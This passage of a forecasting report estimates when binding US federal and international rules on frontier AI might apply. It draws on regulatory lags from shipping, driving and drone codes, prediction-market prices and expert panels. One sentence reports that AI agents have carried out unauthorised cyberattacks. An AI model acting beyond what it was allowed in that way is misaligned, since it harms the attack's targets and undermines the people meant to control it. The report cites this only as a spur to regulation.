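| Gap between passing a law and applying it | −5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
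| Lawmakers have refused this power before | 0 / 0 / 0 | −5 / −5 / −15 |
| Result | 15 / 60 / 80 | 10 / 40 / 55 |

For most of the seventeen codes, years passed before anyone proposed a rule. Frontier AI is past that stage, since three bills already have detailed text. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Trahan is still talking to her former Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, about the revised FRONTIER Act. The bills matter most in 2030, since all three will lapse in January.

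Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a day-one plan on AI regulation, including outside evaluation of models, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Senator Chris Van Hollen replied by promising to move bills that would require independent evaluation and hold developers liable.

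Hickenlooper put the Democrats' possible total at 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so his party would need at least four Republicans to pass a law that the president would sign. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes, which would require at least eleven Republicans. The Democrats may also not vote together. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group of Democrats that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules.

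In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Congressman Peters backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act partly because it replaced a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place, which pleases Democrats but removes one of the bill's main attractions for Republicans. Both parties negotiated in the autumn, but the Senate Commerce Committee could not agree on a text. Everett and Gold quote its chair, Ted Cruz, as "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though the process might not be quick.

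AI agents have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) links these to the Democrats' push for rules. The attacks justify only a small adjustment to the estimated dates, because accidents at sea and in hospitals prompted officials to start work but did not produce law quickly. An incident that killed people or shut down a power grid would justify a much larger adjustment.

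Companies have asked for rules too. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and an evaluation stage before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Industry demand helped the codes for gas-fuelled ships and medium-risk drone flights, and it should help a disclosure statute. This demand adds nothing to the second column because the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a model.

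The president's opposition lowers the forecast most for 2027. It also lowers the forecast for 2030, because a statute signed by a new president in spring 2029 would not apply until spring 2030 if it had the one-year preparation period in the July FRONTIER Act. The same delay is why the forecast for 2027 is 15%, although the chance that Congress passes such a law by then is nearer 20%.

Lawmakers are most reluctant to grant the power to block. The deduction for 2035 is large because the governors of California and New York both refused that power, and because the seventeen cases undercount proposals that never became law. But the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, so a blocking power could take effect before the ordinary duties do.

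The international figure needs a different correction because the six past cases all went through existing bodies such as IMO, and frontier AI has no such body. The 75% in the table is the chance of conversion if one exists. Multiplying by one in four, a guess at the chance that governments create one in time, gives 4% for 2030 and 19% for 2035. An even chance would double both figures. The guess would be lower if pressure for an agreement had not grown. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international deal to slow AI down.

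### Other start dates and other classes

The table below recalculates the unadjusted forecast for the federal statute under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Start at the Seoul pledge, 21 May 2024 | 18% | 27% | 64% |
| Start at the EU's AI ethics guidelines, April 2019 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Use all seventeen cases | 6% | 25% | 67% |
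| Use only the six American cases | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Count to the day the law passes | 0% | 25% | 81% |
| Halve every past lag | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures for 2030 stay between 20% and 30% unless every lag is halved. Using the Seoul pledge instead of the White House commitments barely changes the forecast. Using only American cases lowers it a good deal, as expected, since the United States still has no general rule on automated driving.

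Two rows give the same answer at every date because the data run out. The longest finished national case took 8.5 years, and every code that has gone longer than that is still waiting, so the formula cannot give a higher chance for a later year. The main forecast has the same limit, so its 60% for 2035 is really the figure for early 2032. The FAA's rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight is due, and if it soon applies, the 2035 figure rises to 70%, which is one more reason to adjust it upwards.

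Halving every lag is the most interesting change, because AI laws in California, the EU and South Korea arrived faster than any of the seventeen cases. With lags that short, there would be an even chance of the federal statute by the end of 2027. The main forecast assumes longer lags because since 2023 the federal government has produced only one short-lived reporting rule and several voluntary schemes for AI.

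Single precedents from outside the four fields give dates too extreme to use. If AI followed bank capital rules, which took 2.5 years, the statute would already be in force. If it followed synthetic DNA screening, which took seventeen years to become even a condition of federal grants, the chance of the statute being in force would be close to zero until 2040.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts on AI regulation mostly cover American legislation and short periods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether the government would pass a law before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulated AI systems or their development. Laws that only funded research, defined AI or set up a study committee did not count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

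A Polymarket question lets traders bet real money on whether a federal AI safety bill will become law before 2027. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported a price of 13% on 30 May 2026, with about $99,000 traded since the previous November. An undated copy of the question, *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, shows 27.5%. The wording is broad enough to count a law that stopped AI systems from dealing with customers in some setting, though such a law would do nothing about the dangers of frontier models.

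A question on the forecasting site Metaculus also covers 2026. It resolves yes if a statute or executive order places at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or user of AI. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money market, is titled *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* and has stood at 26%. A second copy, with almost no trading, has stood at 37%. Executive orders take much less time than statutes, so this outcome should be more likely than the federal statute defined above.

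Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* has more specific options and is closer to that definition. Its traders gave a 13% chance to restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing before 3 January 2027, and a 43% chance to restrictions on deepfakes of real people. Congress has moved further on deepfakes, the narrower subject. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. In another Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, traders gave a 24% chance to a federal law overriding state AI rules.

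All these questions close within a month of 5 December 2026. With the Senate talks stalled and this Congress about to end, the chance of a frontier safety statute in that time is about 1%, well below any of the market prices. Most of those prices probably date from earlier in the year, and markets with little trading are slow to correct. RAND's forecasters gave the same 1% in a similar situation a year earlier and were right.

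None of these questions extends beyond January 2027, so there are no market prices to check the 2030 and 2035 figures against. Longer-range forecasts exist, but they draw on few people. *AI risk and policy forecasts* came from a workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios set in 2030, and teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then answered forecasting questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

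### The dates beside forecasts of AI capability

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. About a year later, in November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

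One early result in 2026 is consistent with the panel's forecast of 60% by 2040, but it shows how hard it is for a legislature to time a rule by expert opinion. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its provisions for 18 months, longer than the time between the forecast and the result. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

Experts disagree greatly about what comes next. Murphy and colleagues found that the LEAP panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in November 2026 of a time "as we approach superintelligence". The panel's answers on the speed of AI progress also need careful reading. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's public announcement, pointed out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario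 in December 2030. An answer of 30% is therefore a guess that 30% of panellists would choose that scenario, but the Institute at first reported such answers as the probability of the scenario itself.

If the company leaders are right, only the next few years matter, and the forecast puts the chance of a federal statute applying by the end of 2027 at 15%. A statute arriving around 2030 could then be several years late. On the panel's slower view, it could still come before the most dangerous systems.

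### If international rules take as long as they did for ships or cars

The G7 code of conduct of 30 October 2023 is the first voluntary text on frontier AI that governments agreed internationally. The dates below are that date plus the time past international rules took to go from voluntary to binding.

| Precedent | Lag in years | Same lag from the G7 code |
|---|---|---|
| UN rule on automated lane keeping | 7.0 | Late 2030 |
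| Ship safety management (ISM Code) | 8.7 | Mid-2032 |
| UN rules on automated driving in general | 13.0 | Late 2036 |
| Ships in polar waters | 14.0 | Late 2037 |
| Autonomous ships (MASS Code), if on time | 15.5 | Spring 2039 |

The earliest date comes from a rule for one feature on one kind of road. A treaty on frontier models would look more like the general driving rules, and it would have no body like the World Forum to write it. The MASS Code suggests a similar date by another method. IMO expects 9.7 years to pass between the start of drafting and the compulsory code. At that pace, AI negotiations that began in January 2027 would finish in autumn 2036.

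National law and the companies' own controls would then be the only controls on frontier models for about ten years. Rules written for the models of 2030 could also be out of date before they became binding. Negotiators could reduce that risk by putting general duties in the treaty and technical limits in an annex that they can amend by tacit acceptance, which would be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

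### Can interim measures act sooner?

Some doubt that the lags matter because governments need not wait for a statute or a treaty, and the record partly supports them. The Commerce Department began requiring reports on large training runs six months after the White House commitments. It used existing powers to demand export licences from Anthropic. According to the dates Stan lists, the companies in the White House accord are to hire outside auditors within 93 days of signing it.

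Each of these fast measures has a drawback. The reporting requirement lasted about a year before President Trump revoked the order behind it. The testing framework from his June order was ready in two months but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, was still unpublished in September. The accord is voluntary, and Duball reads it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. American carmakers made a similar promise about emergency braking in 2016, and it helped postpone a stricter law.

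Interim measures are therefore the most likely source of any new federal control on frontier developers before the end of 2027, and the least likely to survive a change of president. They will last longer if Congress later writes them into law, as California did with the companies' safety frameworks. An auditor hired in December 2026 would give Congress a basis for legislation if the findings reach the people drafting the bill.
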